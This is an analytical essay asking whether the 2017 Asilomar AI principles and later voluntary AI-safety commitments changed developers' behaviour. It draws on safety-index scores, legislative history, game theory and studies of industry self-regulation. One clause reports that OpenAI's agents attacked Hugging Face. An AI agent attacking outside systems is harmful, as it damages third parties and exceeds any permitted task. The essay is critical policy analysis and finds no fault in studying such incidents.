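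Changes over time give no better support. Among the seven companies in both summer editions of the index, the lead shrank from 0.52 in 2025 to 0.31. The overall lead seems to have held steady, but it now reflects the low scores of Alibaba Cloud and Mistral, which have since joined the index. xAI lost 0.58 points in that year while OpenAI and Google DeepMind gained. The leaders of all three companies had signed the same text in 2017, so something more recent must have moved those scores.

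The comparison could also miss a real effect. If the principles changed what everyone in the field considered acceptable, developers whose leaders didn't sign would have improved too, leaving little difference between the groups. Amodei and Jack Clark heard the discussions at Asilomar whether or not they signed. Comparing companies also can't separate the influence of the 2017 principles from that of later pledges. Altman, Hassabis and Amodei all signed the Center for AI Safety's 2023 statement on extinction, and Fortune reported that Amodei also signed the July 2026 staff statement on pacing AI.

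### Can the institute grade its own signatories?

The Future of Life Institute organized the drafting of the principles, so it has an interest in showing that they worked. It also campaigns for laws, which gives it an interest in showing that voluntary promises fail. The second interest might lead it to grade every company lower, but that alone would not change the difference between signatory-led developers and the rest.

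Outside experts assign the grades, which is a real safeguard, but some have ties to the dispute. Stuart Russell signed the principles, and Sneha Revanur founded Encode, one of the nonprofits that OpenAI subpoenaed in 2025. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) pointed out that several reviewers share the institute's serious concerns about advanced AI. This doesn't show that anyone graded unfairly, but the institute keeps individual grades confidential, so outsiders can't check whether Russell graded fellow signatories more leniently than the other reviewers did, or whether Revanur graded OpenAI more harshly.

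A company can earn credit on two indicators by answering the institute's own survey and by endorsing its 2025 statement on superintelligence, but neither action makes a model safer.

Mistral raised a more important objection when it told Axios that the index penalizes developers that release their models' weights. The company argued that its customers can build in the safety controls they need and that anyone can examine open models. One indicator does cover whether a developer prevents customers from removing safeguards by retraining a model, and preventing this is very hard once the weights are public. Mistral, DeepSeek, Alibaba and Z.ai have all released weights for major models. If the index treats open developers too harshly, it exaggerates the signatory-led developers' lead.

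The index also misses much of what the principles cover. No indicator measures how a company shares its profits, and evidence collection ended before OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face and before OpenAI paused work on Astra. The nine companies do not include Safe Superintelligence, which Ilya Sutskever runs. It publishes almost nothing, so including it would probably have lowered the signatories' average.

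The reviewers' written findings say more about promises than the averages do. The reviewers concluded that leaders' reassuring statements diverged from their companies' conduct at Google DeepMind, OpenAI and xAI, the three developers led by signatories. They also found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or abandoned pledges to pause at certain danger levels. Signatories lead two of those four, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, so a leader's 2017 signature evidently did not prevent a company from backing away from a later, more specific commitment.

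### Two resolutions in California

California's legislature gave the principles their most official endorsement on 30 August 2018, when it adopted a resolution of support, ACR 215, with no votes against. Its sponsor, Kevin Kiley, said it would help to reinforce "California's competitive edge", although the principles express concern about competition. The Future of Life Institute called the vote historic but acknowledged that the principles did not create enforceable policies. The resolution expressed the legislature's opinion and required nothing of OpenAI, Google or anyone else.

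In June 2023 another legislator, Josh Hoover, introduced a nearly identical resolution, ACR 96. AGORA lists it as enacted on 30 November 2024, but CalMatters' *ACR 96* (2023) lists it as "Failed".

The legislative history supports CalMatters. The Assembly adopted the resolution 74 to 0 on 14 August 2023, and nine days later the Senate sent it to its Judiciary Committee. Open States' *ACR 96* (2023) records no later action. AGORA's date, 30 November 2024, was the last day of California's two-year session, when unfinished measures lapse, so AGORA probably recorded the resolution's expiry as its enactment.

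ACR 96 never received the chapter number that marks a successful resolution. CalMatters' *SCR 17* (2023) shows that the secretary of state gave one to another AI resolution, which supported President Biden's *Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights*, on the day that ACR 96 went to the Judiciary Committee.

ACR 96 drew no opposition, but the Assembly committee's analysis lists no registered supporters, so neither the institute nor any signatory-led developer formally asked legislators to pass it. In July 2023, when this happened, Altman was telling governments around the world that AI needed rules. Registering support would have taken little effort, and the fact that none of them did suggests that by then the principles mattered little even to the people who had signed them.

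### Later codes

The Future of Life Institute describes the principles as "broadly recognized as formative" for later work on AI ethics and governance. A good test of that claim is the 2019 *Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence* from the OECD, an organization of mostly rich countries. It was the first AI standard that governments agreed on, and the G20 drew its own AI principles from it a month later.

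| Subject | Asilomar, 2017 | OECD, 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| Safety | "safe and secure throughout their operational lifetime" (6) | "robust, secure and safe throughout their entire lifecycle" |
| Sharing | Prosperity "should be shared broadly" (15) | Benefits "broadly and fairly shared" |
| Research funding | "computer science, economics, law, ethics, and social studies" (2) | Technical issues and "social, legal and ethical implications" |
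| Autonomous weapons, self-improving AI, superintelligence | Principles 18, 22 and 23 | Nothing |

The OECD's wording on safety is very similar to that of the Asilomar principles. But engineers had long spoken of keeping a system safe throughout its lifecycle, and the institute compiled its own first draft from earlier reports, so both texts may draw on the same sources. The OECD's preamble mentions human rights law and the UN's development goals by name, but not the principles. It refers only to work in other "governmental and non-governmental fora", which could include Asilomar and many other meetings. More than 50 experts worked on the OECD text over four meetings, and their recollections or drafts would be better evidence of whether it borrowed from the principles than the similar wording is.

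The Asilomar principles were most distinctive on autonomous weapons, self-improving AI and superintelligence, and the OECD recommendation covers none of these. The OECD also added a review requirement, which the principles lacked, by instructing a committee to report after five years, and regularly after that, on how the recommendation was working.

Two developers where signatories worked published company documents in 2018. Of the two, OpenAI's Charter is more likely to have been directly influenced by the principles. It promises to "actively cooperate" with other institutions, a phrase also used in principle 5, and its promise to stop competing with a careful rival addresses the same danger of a race between developers. However, the Charter doesn't mention Asilomar, and OpenAI's founders had worried about a race before they went there. The principles may have supplied some of the language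 for a commitment that OpenAI wanted to make anyway.

Google's AI principles of June 2018 show less sign of Asilomar's influence. They include a commitment to avoid unfair bias, which the Asilomar text never mentions. The staff protest against Project Maven is a more obvious reason for them. Google might have published something similar later without that protest, but it had not done so in the previous 16 months, even though Hassabis and Jeff Dean had signed the Asilomar principles.

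*The Asilomar Principles for Governing AI Applications in Nuclear and Biological Security* (Berke, Herzog and colleagues, 2026) sets out a new code, following a conference at the same site in April 2026. The choice of name shows that Asilomar still carries prestige among people who write such codes, some of it owed to the biologists who met there in 1975.

### Who has used the principles against a developer?

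The principles could still influence signatories years later if others quoted them back. The clearest example is the institute's own open letter of March 2023. *Pause Giant AI Experiments* quotes principle 20, which calls for planning for advanced AI with commensurate care and resources, and then says that "this level of planning and management is not happening". Musk signed both the principles and the letter, so a signatory joined in using the principles to criticize AI laboratories.

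The attempt had little force because the letter accused laboratories in general, without naming OpenAI or Google, and relied on one of the seven untestable principles. Principle 5 or 21 would have given a developer something specific to answer.

Musk's lawsuit against Altman was a much better opportunity to invoke the principles. Both men had signed them, including their call for AI to benefit all of humanity, and were now in court over whether OpenAI had betrayed that purpose. Yet the principles do not appear to have played any part in the case. Musk's central claim was that OpenAI and Microsoft had tried to "steal a charity", according to Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial* (2026). His lawyers had a sensible reason to focus on the $38 million he gave, since a gift to a charity can create legal duties, unlike a signature on an open letter.

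KTVU's *Live updates* describes trial evidence that included Greg Brockman's private journal, text messages and emails. If the principles had influenced decisions, private records like these would probably show it, for example in a message asking whether a plan was compatible with what Altman had signed. No such evidence seems to have come to light. When Sutskever and Brockman resisted Musk's demand for control in a 2017 email, they appealed to OpenAI's founding purpose rather than to principle 23, which would have suited their argument well.

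Employees also seem to have relied on other texts. The staff who protested at Google in 2018, and those who left OpenAI in 2024 or lost their jobs there in 2026, criticized decisions and broken promises inside their own companies. No court or regulator appears to have cited the principles against a developer. Somebody may have changed a decision by raising the principles in an unrecorded meeting. But after nearly ten years, several lawsuits and many leaks, the lack of any documented case is fairly strong evidence that this was rare.

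### The institute's move from principles to law

The Future of Life Institute now relies much less on voluntary promises, and its list of open letters shows how its requests have changed.

| Date | What the institute asked for | From whom | Signatures |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2017 | Support for 23 principles | Researchers and developers | 5,720 |
| March 2023 | A pause of at least six months in training the most powerful models | AI laboratories | 31,810 |
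| October 2023 | Three specific policies, in a letter about licensing AI | US government | – |
| February 2024 | Long-term leadership on AI, climate, pandemics and nuclear weapons | World leaders | 2,672 |
| October 2025 | A prohibition on superintelligence until it is safe and has public support | Governments | 106,385 |

In 2017 the institute sought agreement from the people who build AI, but by March 2026 it was gathering allies to put pressure on them. In 2018 Jessica Cussins, who then led its policy work on AI, wanted "new norms" to counteract racing. By February 2026 Max Tegmark was asking lawmakers to pass limits on military AI. The next month the institute endorsed *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026), which calls for humans to stay in charge of AI. The other organizations behind it include trade unions, religious groups and consumer advocates, but no frontier developer.

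The Future of Life Institute still tries to influence companies directly. It publishes the index partly to create "reputational pressure", which requires someone to check companies' conduct and publish the results, and nobody did this for the principles. Tegmark told Axios that the index was already affecting discussions inside companies, citing as evidence that more than half of them had answered the latest survey. But answering a survey is a small concession, and xAI, which had answered the earlier ones, did not answer this one.

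This change of strategy doesn't prove that the principles failed, because AI is far more capable than it was in 2017, and an organization might reasonably begin with broad agreement and ask for laws once the danger became more concrete. But the institute wrote in the 2023 letter that laboratories were not following principle 20. It had good reason to want its principles to succeed, so its judgment deserves more weight than the same complaint from a rival campaign.

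### Does shaping later rules count as success?

Defenders of the principles could accept all this and still call them a success. They could argue that a declaration works by giving legislators ideas and wording, and that the resulting rules apply to everyone, including DeepSeek and Mistral, whose leaders are not known to have signed anything at Asilomar. Principle 3 calls for this kind of exchange between researchers and policy-makers. Even if the text changed no signatory's mind, leading to one good law could do more for safety than winning sincere commitments from a hundred signatories.

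That argument's standard for success is right, but each step needs evidence. The principles must have shaped a later text, that text must have shaped a binding rule, and the rule must have made a developer do something it would not have done otherwise. If each step has an even chance, given the one before, the probability that all three happened is one in eight.

In the known cases, the principles' influence can't be traced all the way through law to developers' conduct. The principles reached California's legislature in a 2018 resolution, but it bound nobody. The OECD's recommendation has influenced law, and the European Union's AI Act closely follows its definition of an AI system, but the Asilomar principles contain no such definition. California's transparency law binds OpenAI and its rivals, and its disclosure rules are in the spirit of principle 4. However, no public evidence traces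 those rules to Asilomar, and legislators had plenty of more recent reasons to want them. Even if the principles had led to a law that changed what developers did, signatories who merely obeyed it would not deserve the credit.

On this evidence, signing probably changed very little about what developers did. The principles had a more visible influence on people who write declarations. The index can't rule out a modest effect on developers, and the most plausible example is the Charter's language on cooperation. The case for an effect is weakest for xAI, which Musk founded six years after he signed and which has the lowest score of any American developer in the index.

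## When declarations without penalties change behavior

The lack of a penalty for breaking the Asilomar principles doesn't by itself explain why signing them changed so little. People keep many agreements that nobody could enforce, such as a plan to meet for lunch, because keeping them suits everyone involved. Economists call a statement cheap talk if the speaker gives up nothing to make it and faces no penalty for breaking it. Cheap talk can still change what people do, depending largely on what the speaker would gain by lying.

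*Cheap Talk* (Farrell and Rabin, 1996) gives the example of Sally, who is applying to a company that doesn't know how able she is. If too hard a job would exhaust her and too easy a job would bore her, she has no reason to lie, and the company can just ask her. If she wants the harder job whatever her ability, perhaps because it pays better, she will always claim to be able, so the company learns nothing from her answer. If she is tempted to exaggerate only a little, the company may be able to believe a vague answer but not a precise one.

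The company could also ignore everything Sally says. Game theory can't rule this out, because a speaker nobody believes has no reason to choose her words carefully. Farrell and Rabin think real people rarely behave this way, and instead start from the ordinary meaning of the words and then ask why the speaker wants them to believe it. A rival could have asked the same question about Altman's or Musk's signature in 2017.

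### Two developers and a promise

Suppose two developers must each decide whether to test their next model carefully or rush it out. The table shows what each gains, with developer A's gain first.

| | B is careful | B rushes |
|---|---|---|
| A is careful | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| A rushes | 3, 0 | 2, 2 |

Both do best if both are careful. But a developer that is careful alone gets nothing, because its customers leave for the rival. If A thinks that B will be careful with probability p, A can expect

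- from being careful: 4p + 0(1 − p) = 4p
- from rushing: 3p + 2(1 − p) = 2 + p

A expects to do better by being careful only if 4p is greater than 2 + p, where p is its estimate of the probability that B will be careful. That requires p to be above two-thirds. At 60%, A expects 2.4 from care and 2.6 from rushing, so it rushes, even though it would prefer both to be careful. If B then makes a statement that raises A's estimate to 75%, A expects 3 from care and 2.75 from rushing, so it tests its model properly. The statement changes A's conduct even though nobody could punish B for breaking it. Game theorists call this situation a stag hunt, after hunters who can catch a stag only together but can each catch a hare alone.

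Now suppose that rushing alone yields 5 instead of 3. A can expect 5p + 2(1 − p), or 2 + 3p, from rushing and 4p from being careful. Rushing is better at any probability, because 4p exceeds 2 + 3p only if p is above 2. Even if A were certain that B would be careful, it would rush and get 5 rather than 4. B reasons in the same way, so both rush and get 2 each. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and B's promise of care can't help, because A does better by rushing whether or not it believes the promise.

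Additional rivals make cooperation harder in a stag hunt too. If a single rushing competitor can spoil the benefits of care, A must be more than two-thirds sure that all its rivals will be careful. With five rivals who decide independently, it must be about 92% sure of each one, since 0.92 to the fifth power is roughly two-thirds.

### Do people keep such promises?

The game theorist Robert Aumann pointed out that even in a stag hunt like this one, A should learn nothing from B's promise to be careful. B wants A to be careful even if B plans to rush, because B then gets 3 instead of the 2 it would get if both rushed. B would therefore make the promise whatever it planned to do.

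*Self-Serving Cheap Talk* (Charness, 2000) tested this objection on 252 people in Barcelona, almost all of them students. They played ten rounds, each with a randomly drawn anonymous partner, and earned about $10 on average. In some sessions, one player in each pair first sent the other a written note stating their intended move. One version of the game had the same two-thirds threshold that the two developers face.

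| Game | Both cooperated, no notes | Both cooperated, with notes |
|---|---|---|
| Stag hunt, threshold of two-thirds | 21% | 84% |
| Stag hunt, threshold of seven-eighths | 17% | 86% |
| Prisoner's dilemma | Not tested | 2% |

In the stag hunts, an unenforceable note made the best outcome several times more likely, despite Aumann's argument. In the prisoner's dilemma, players made 71 promises to cooperate and kept seven. Such promises therefore worked very well when players could gain by keeping them, but almost never when players always earned more by breaking them.

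When players had to choose their move before writing the note, both cooperated only 38% of the time, compared with 88% when the note came first in the same version of the game. A company's safety statement may likewise persuade rivals less if they think the company has already settled its plans.

Other experiments found smaller effects. Charness describes one by Clark, Kay and Sefton in which both players announced their intentions at the same time, in a game open to Aumann's objection. Players announced the cooperative move 81% of the time but chose it only 42%, compared with 19% when they couldn't communicate. This setup is closer to Asilomar, where rivals all endorsed the same text. Charness also cites research in which small, fixed groups settled on the best outcome and large groups did not.

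Players can look at a rival's past actions instead of relying on its statements. In *Do Actions Speak Louder Than Words?* (Duffy and Feltovich, 2000), students in Pittsburgh played games under three conditions: with no information about their partner, with a message from one player about their intentions, or with one player seeing the other's previous move. In a stag hunt, the two players' moves matched in 51% of rounds without information, 67% when one player could see a past move and 84% with messages. In a prisoner's dilemma, messages and past moves each raised cooperation from 22% to 40%.

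Forty percent is much higher than the 10 percent of promises that players kept in Barcelona. A likely reason is that players had less to gain by cheating in Pittsburgh. Betraying a cooperative partner earned an extra 10 points there, on top of 70, and an extra 30 in Barcelona, on top of 90. The experiments therefore suggest that nonbinding promises can still do some good in a prisoner's dilemma if cheating gains little.

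The behavior of students playing for small sums is a weak guide to how companies worth hundreds of billions of dollars will behave. The students could also see everyone's payoffs on a sheet of paper, whereas OpenAI can only guess what Google would gain by releasing a model three months early.

### Which game are AI developers in?

Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, studied this problem while all three worked at OpenAI. Their model has the same structure as the game above, with letters in place of numbers. Let a be the payoff when both developers are careful, b for being careful alone, c for rushing alone and d when both rush. Care then pays if

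pa + (1 − p)b > pc + (1 − p)d

A developer therefore has more reason to be careful if it trusts its rival more (higher p), if shared care is worth more (higher a) or if being careful alone hurts it less (higher b). It also has more reason if it would gain less by rushing alone (lower c) or if everyone rushing would be worse for all of them (lower d). A declaration mainly affects p, while laws and customers can change the payoffs. If courts made developers pay for the harm their models caused, rushing alone might be worth 3 instead of 5, which would turn the prisoner's dilemma into a stag hunt. Askell and colleagues suggest that something like this explains why drug companies, which also race one another, don't usually abandon safety.

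"The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development" (2019) suggests that the Asilomar principles could help build trust between developers. If developers wrongly believe that their rivals don't care about safety, a public statement can correct them, and each developer also knows that the others have seen it. But the paper concedes that such statements are "still abstract", and it leaves open whether AI development is a collective action problem. It might not be if arriving first is worth less than people assume, since a company that enters a market later can learn from the leader's mistakes.

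The companies' own descriptions don't settle the question. Martin described a prisoner's dilemma in which each company wants assurance about the other before it slows down, but that situation is strictly a stag hunt. In a true prisoner's dilemma, the assurance would be useless because each company would gain by rushing even if it were certain the other would hold back. The engineering professor Fauchet (2026) describes something closer to a true prisoner's dilemma in *The AI race needs global rules, not voluntary promises*, where he argues that voluntary limits "reward whoever ignores them".

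Aumann's objection also applies to the companies' calls for a slowdown. A chief executive who would slow down if others did has reason to call for a slowdown, but so does one who plans to overtake rivals once they slow. A company's conduct is a better guide to its intentions. Anthropic decided to delay training by six weeks without waiting for other developers, which suggests that a developer can manage a short delay alone. No frontier developer has accepted a delay of a year or more on its own.

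Whether a declaration changes behavior probably depends on the safety measure. It has a reasonable chance of influencing measures such as publishing a model's test results on the day of its release, because a company gives up little by doing so and gains little by being the only one that doesn't. A declaration is very unlikely to persuade anyone to accept a long pause, because a developer that stopped for two years while rivals continued could lose its place in the industry.

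Developers also face one another repeatedly, and this can make care worthwhile even when rushing alone pays 5. Suppose both stay careful until one rushes, after which both always rush. A developer that breaks the arrangement gains 1 point at once (5 instead of 4) and loses 2 points in every later round (2 instead of 4). If r is the chance, after each round, that there will be another, the expected number of later rounds is r / (1 − r), so staying careful pays if

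2r / (1 − r) > 1

which is true whenever r is above one-third.

But this works only if rivals notice when a developer has rushed, and outsiders can rarely see which tests a company has skipped. It also requires later rounds in which rivals can retaliate. Askell and colleagues note that very rapid progress would make AI development more like a game played only once. A developer that expects its next model to give it a decisive lead doesn't need to fear retaliation, so promises about superintelligence could lose their force when people need them most.

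### A code of ethics for programmers

Real codes and pledges have mostly had disappointing results. In *Does ACM's Code of Ethics Change Ethical Decision Making in Software Development?*, McNamara, Smith and Murphy-Hill (2018) tested the code of the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), a professional society. They asked 63 software engineering students and 105 professional developers to imagine they had just joined a company and decide what they would do in 11 situations. About half the participants learned only that the company had strong ethical standards. The others learned that its culture was built on the ACM code, saw a short version and could open the full text.

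The code made no statistically significant difference in any of the 11 situations, for students or professionals. One situation resembled the Volkswagen scandal, in which software detected emissions tests and made cars run more cleanly during them. Among the professionals, 21 of the 49 who had seen the code (43%) were willing to write such software, compared with 21 of the 56 who had not (38%).

The experiment has several limits. It measured what people thought they would do rather than what they did, and it offered only two actions and an "unsure" option. A larger sample might have revealed a small effect. The comparison group had also heard about strong ethical standards, so the experiment tested what a written code adds to a general appeal to ethics. The participants hadn't chosen the code, whereas everyone who signed the Asilomar principles did so voluntarily. The paper cites six earlier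 studies in other fields that found fewer unethical decisions when a code was present, and two that found no effect.

A news story may have influenced the students more than the code did. Nineteen of them recognized the Volkswagen case, and none of those would write the cheating software, while 12 of the other 44 would. Students who follow the news might be more careful for other reasons, so this doesn't prove that the scandal changed anyone's mind. But the 19 knew that Volkswagen had paid heavily for cheating, while the code gave no example of anyone being penalized for a breach.

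### The chemical industry's promise

Responsible Care, a program that American chemical companies started in 1989, is a closer match for a declaration by an industry. Public opinion of the industry had worsened during the 1980s, especially after an accident at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. The main trade association required every member to adopt ten guiding principles and six codes containing more than 100 management practices. The codes described what companies should do but set no targets for results. For example, a company had to keep reducing its waste but could decide by how much, and in theory could comply by using less office paper.

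Each company assessed its own progress and reported it to the association once a year. The association could expel members for persistent violations but never had. A board member described the association's approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist".

In *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, King and Lenox (2000) checked whether members of the program polluted less. American factories have had to report their toxic chemical releases to the government since 1987. King and Lenox used these reports up to 1996, weighted each chemical by toxicity, and compared every factory with others of similar size in the same branch of the industry. Their data covered 3,606 factories and about 1,500 companies. Of these companies, 130 belonged to the program in 1990 and 160 in 1996.

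"Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions", a 2000 study of the chemical industry's Responsible Care program, found that companies that polluted more than similar businesses were more likely to join. After joining, members improved no faster than non-members and, in some versions of the analysis, more slowly. The industry as a whole cut its toxicity-weighted emissions by nearly half over the period, so a member could truthfully advertise a large improvement that the program had not caused.

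King and Lenox suggest that Responsible Care worked as a smoke screen. Before it existed, the public could learn something from how each company responded to criticism. Afterwards, good and bad companies could all point to the same membership. A list of signatories can have the same effect. Altman, Hassabis and Musk all endorsed the Asilomar Principles and have behaved quite differently since.

The evidence is inconclusive. The slower improvement was no longer statistically significant once the analysis allowed for permanent differences between companies, and members may have reported their emissions more honestly than others. The study also didn't measure accidents or workers' safety, which the codes covered. According to the Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002), the industry replied that it had since replaced the old codes and added a mandatory security program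 that outsiders verified. That answers criticism of the later program, but it also implies that self-assessment hadn't been enough.

American nuclear power companies did better with their own association, which they set up to inspect plants and share good practice. King and Lenox cite research by Joseph Rees, who judged it highly successful in reducing the risk of accidents. Fewer companies took part, and regulation limited competition between them. The association also twice passed its assessment of a plant to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which in one case ordered a shutdown. The companies had volunteered for inspection, but the inspectors could turn to a regulator with the power to close a plant, so the association's success is little evidence of how well promises without penalties work.

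### Signatures without the board

In August 2019, 181 chief executives in the Business Roundtable, an association of large American companies, signed a statement committing them to serve customers, workers, suppliers and communities as well as shareholders. The legal scholars Lucian Bebchuk and Roberto Tallarita asked the companies who had approved the decision to sign, and only one of the 48 that answered named its board. Boards normally approve major changes in how a company operates, so Bebchuk and Tallarita concluded that most of the chief executives had not expected the statement to require such changes. When they later read the governance documents of more than 100 of these companies, they found most still put shareholders first.

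A company could treat its workers better without rewriting its documents, and some executives may have believed they were already following the statement. Also, fewer than a third of the companies answered the question about approval. Still, asking who approved a signature is also a useful test for the Asilomar principles, and no developer's board is known to have voted on them.

### The White House commitments

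AI companies have since made more specific promises. In 2023, 15 companies agreed to eight voluntary commitments at the White House, and Apple joined them in 2024. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) divides the commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions, such as whether a company had outsiders attack its models to find weaknesses. Two researchers separately answered every question for each of the 16 companies, using only what the companies had published by the end of 2024. They agreed on 76% of the answers and settled the rest with their co-authors.

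| Company | Score |
|---|---|
| OpenAI | 83% |
| Anthropic | 80% |
| Google | 77% |
| Microsoft | 73% |
| Amazon, Meta | 67% |
| IBM | 53% |
| Nvidia, Salesforce | 50% |
| Cohere | 43% |
| Adobe, Inflection, Palantir, Scale AI, Stability AI | 37% |
| Apple | 13% |

The average score was 53%. OpenAI and Google, where Asilomar signatories held senior posts, scored well, but so did Anthropic. Musk's company, xAI, is not included because it never made the commitments. Mustafa Suleyman is partly responsible for Inflection's low score. He ran the company when it signed in July 2023 but left in March 2024, nine months before the researchers stopped collecting evidence.

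Compliance varied even more between commitments. Companies averaged 92% on labeling AI-generated sound and images, but half of them made no models that generate either and passed automatically. They averaged 34% on offering rewards to outsiders who find flaws, and eight companies scored zero. The lowest average was 17%, for protecting model weights from theft, and 11 companies scored zero. Every company reported what its models could do, which also helps promote them. Only Anthropic described a program to detect threats from its own staff, and no company earned the point for helping citizens to understand AI.

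The scores measure published evidence of compliance, which can differ from compliance itself. A company that guards its model weights well but keeps its methods secret gets no credit, even though secrecy about security is sometimes sensible. The researchers also gave credit for a constructive step even if the company did something else that undermined it. Meta's partnerships with child-safety organizations earned it the point for protecting children, although encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of some abuse. Press reports didn't count, so OpenAI lost no points for compressing its tests of GPT-4o into about a week.

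A high score also doesn't show that the promise changed a company's behavior. The seven companies that signed first averaged 69%, and the eight that signed two months later averaged 45%. Wang and colleagues suspect that the early signers' business practices already fit the commitments better. If so, this is the same kind of selection effect that makes it hard to judge the Asilomar signatures. They recommend that future commitments specify what evidence would prove compliance and require companies to report on it, for example after six months.

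### The Seoul commitments and their deadline

In May 2024, at a summit in Seoul, 16 companies including OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and xAI signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, and four more joined later. Each promised to publish a safety framework identifying the risks it would consider intolerable by the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. Each also promised not to develop or release a model if it couldn't keep those risks below its thresholds.

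METR's comparison of frameworks is the best check on what the 20 companies did after promising to publish them. By that count, 12 published a framework, though not necessarily on time, and eight of those set conditions for halting development.

The Seoul promise does seem to have changed what some companies did. OpenAI and Google DeepMind already had frameworks when they signed, so they can't have written them because of it. But Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and xAI all published their first ones in February 2025, the month of the deadline, which is unlikely to be a coincidence. Publishing a document was easy, everyone knew the date, and any journalist could see who had missed it.

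xAI's framework also shows how little a deadline guarantees. The company met the date with its incomplete draft, promised a revised version within three months, and took six. Competition to release models was just as strong in those months, but no summit was approaching.

### What makes a promise bind

Promises that people kept tended to specify an act and a fixed date, and outsiders could check them. Some also carried a penalty, or gave each party good reason to expect that the others would comply. The table shows how the Asilomar principles and the two later sets of commitments score on these five conditions.

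| Condition | Asilomar, 2017 | White House, 2023 | Seoul, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specific act | Fully testable in 4 of 23 principles | In part | Yes |
| Deadline | None | None | February 2025 |
| Outside checking | None arranged | None arranged | Anyone can read the frameworks |
| Penalty | None | None | None |
| Reason to expect rivals to comply | Weak: only individuals signed | Moderate: 16 companies signed, but not xAI | Moderate: 20 companies signed, from several countries |

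Specific wording helps, but it isn't enough to ensure that companies keep a commitment. The White House commitment to reward people who report flaws was among the clearest, yet half the companies published no evidence of keeping it. Vague wording is worse because it lets a company claim success whatever it does, as the chemical producers could with their waste.

Checking seems to matter more, because penalties and trust both depend on it. King and Lenox could expose Responsible Care only because the law already required factories to report their emissions. No comparable public record shows which safety tests AI developers run and which they skip. King and Lenox argue that "informed outsiders" should do the checking, because a trade association is reluctant to embarrass its members and antitrust law limits how far it can punish them.

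Returning to the two developers shows how penalties and checking work together. Suppose that rushing alone pays 5, so that no belief about the rival makes care worthwhile, and that a developer that rushes also loses F points on average in fines or lost customers. Rushing is then worth 2 + 3p − F, and care pays if

p > 2 − F

A penalty of 3 points with a 50% chance of detection gives an average loss of 1.5, so a developer will be careful if it thinks its rival is more likely than not to do the same. If the chance of detection is only 20%, the average loss falls to 0.6. The probability p that the rival is careful would then have to exceed 1.4, which is impossible, so both developers rush as before. A severe penalty can therefore achieve nothing if outsiders are unlikely to detect violations. The penalty doesn't have to come from the law, since customers or staff who leave after a scandal also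 impose one.

The Asilomar principles did have one advantage on the last condition. Leaders of rival laboratories signed the same text at the same time, so each knew that the others had endorsed it. But signing was so easy that a careless developer's leader would have been almost as willing to do it as a careful one's. Suppose A thinks there is a 60% chance that B is careful, and that 90% of careful leaders and 80% of careless ones would sign. After seeing B's signature, A should put the chance that B is careful at

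(0.6 × 0.9) / (0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.8) = 63%

This is still below the two-thirds that A needs, so the signature improves A's opinion of B slightly but doesn't change what A does. Now suppose B makes a promise that would be hard for a careless developer to accept, such as letting outside inspectors talk freely to its staff, and that only 20% of careless leaders would agree to it. The same calculation then gives 87%, which is high enough for A to be careful. In practice, a rival could learn more from the safety tests that OpenAI and Anthropic exchanged in 2025 than from signatures.

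The drafters could have made the principles considerably stronger without any law or fine. For example, principle 5 could have asked each laboratory's leader to publish, by January 2019, the safety tests that the laboratory ran before releasing a system. The Future of Life Institute could then have removed the names of leaders who did not publish them. Most signatories might well have rejected tougher terms, as the drafters could object. Some leaders would have refused to sign, but their rivals would have learned something from the refusal.
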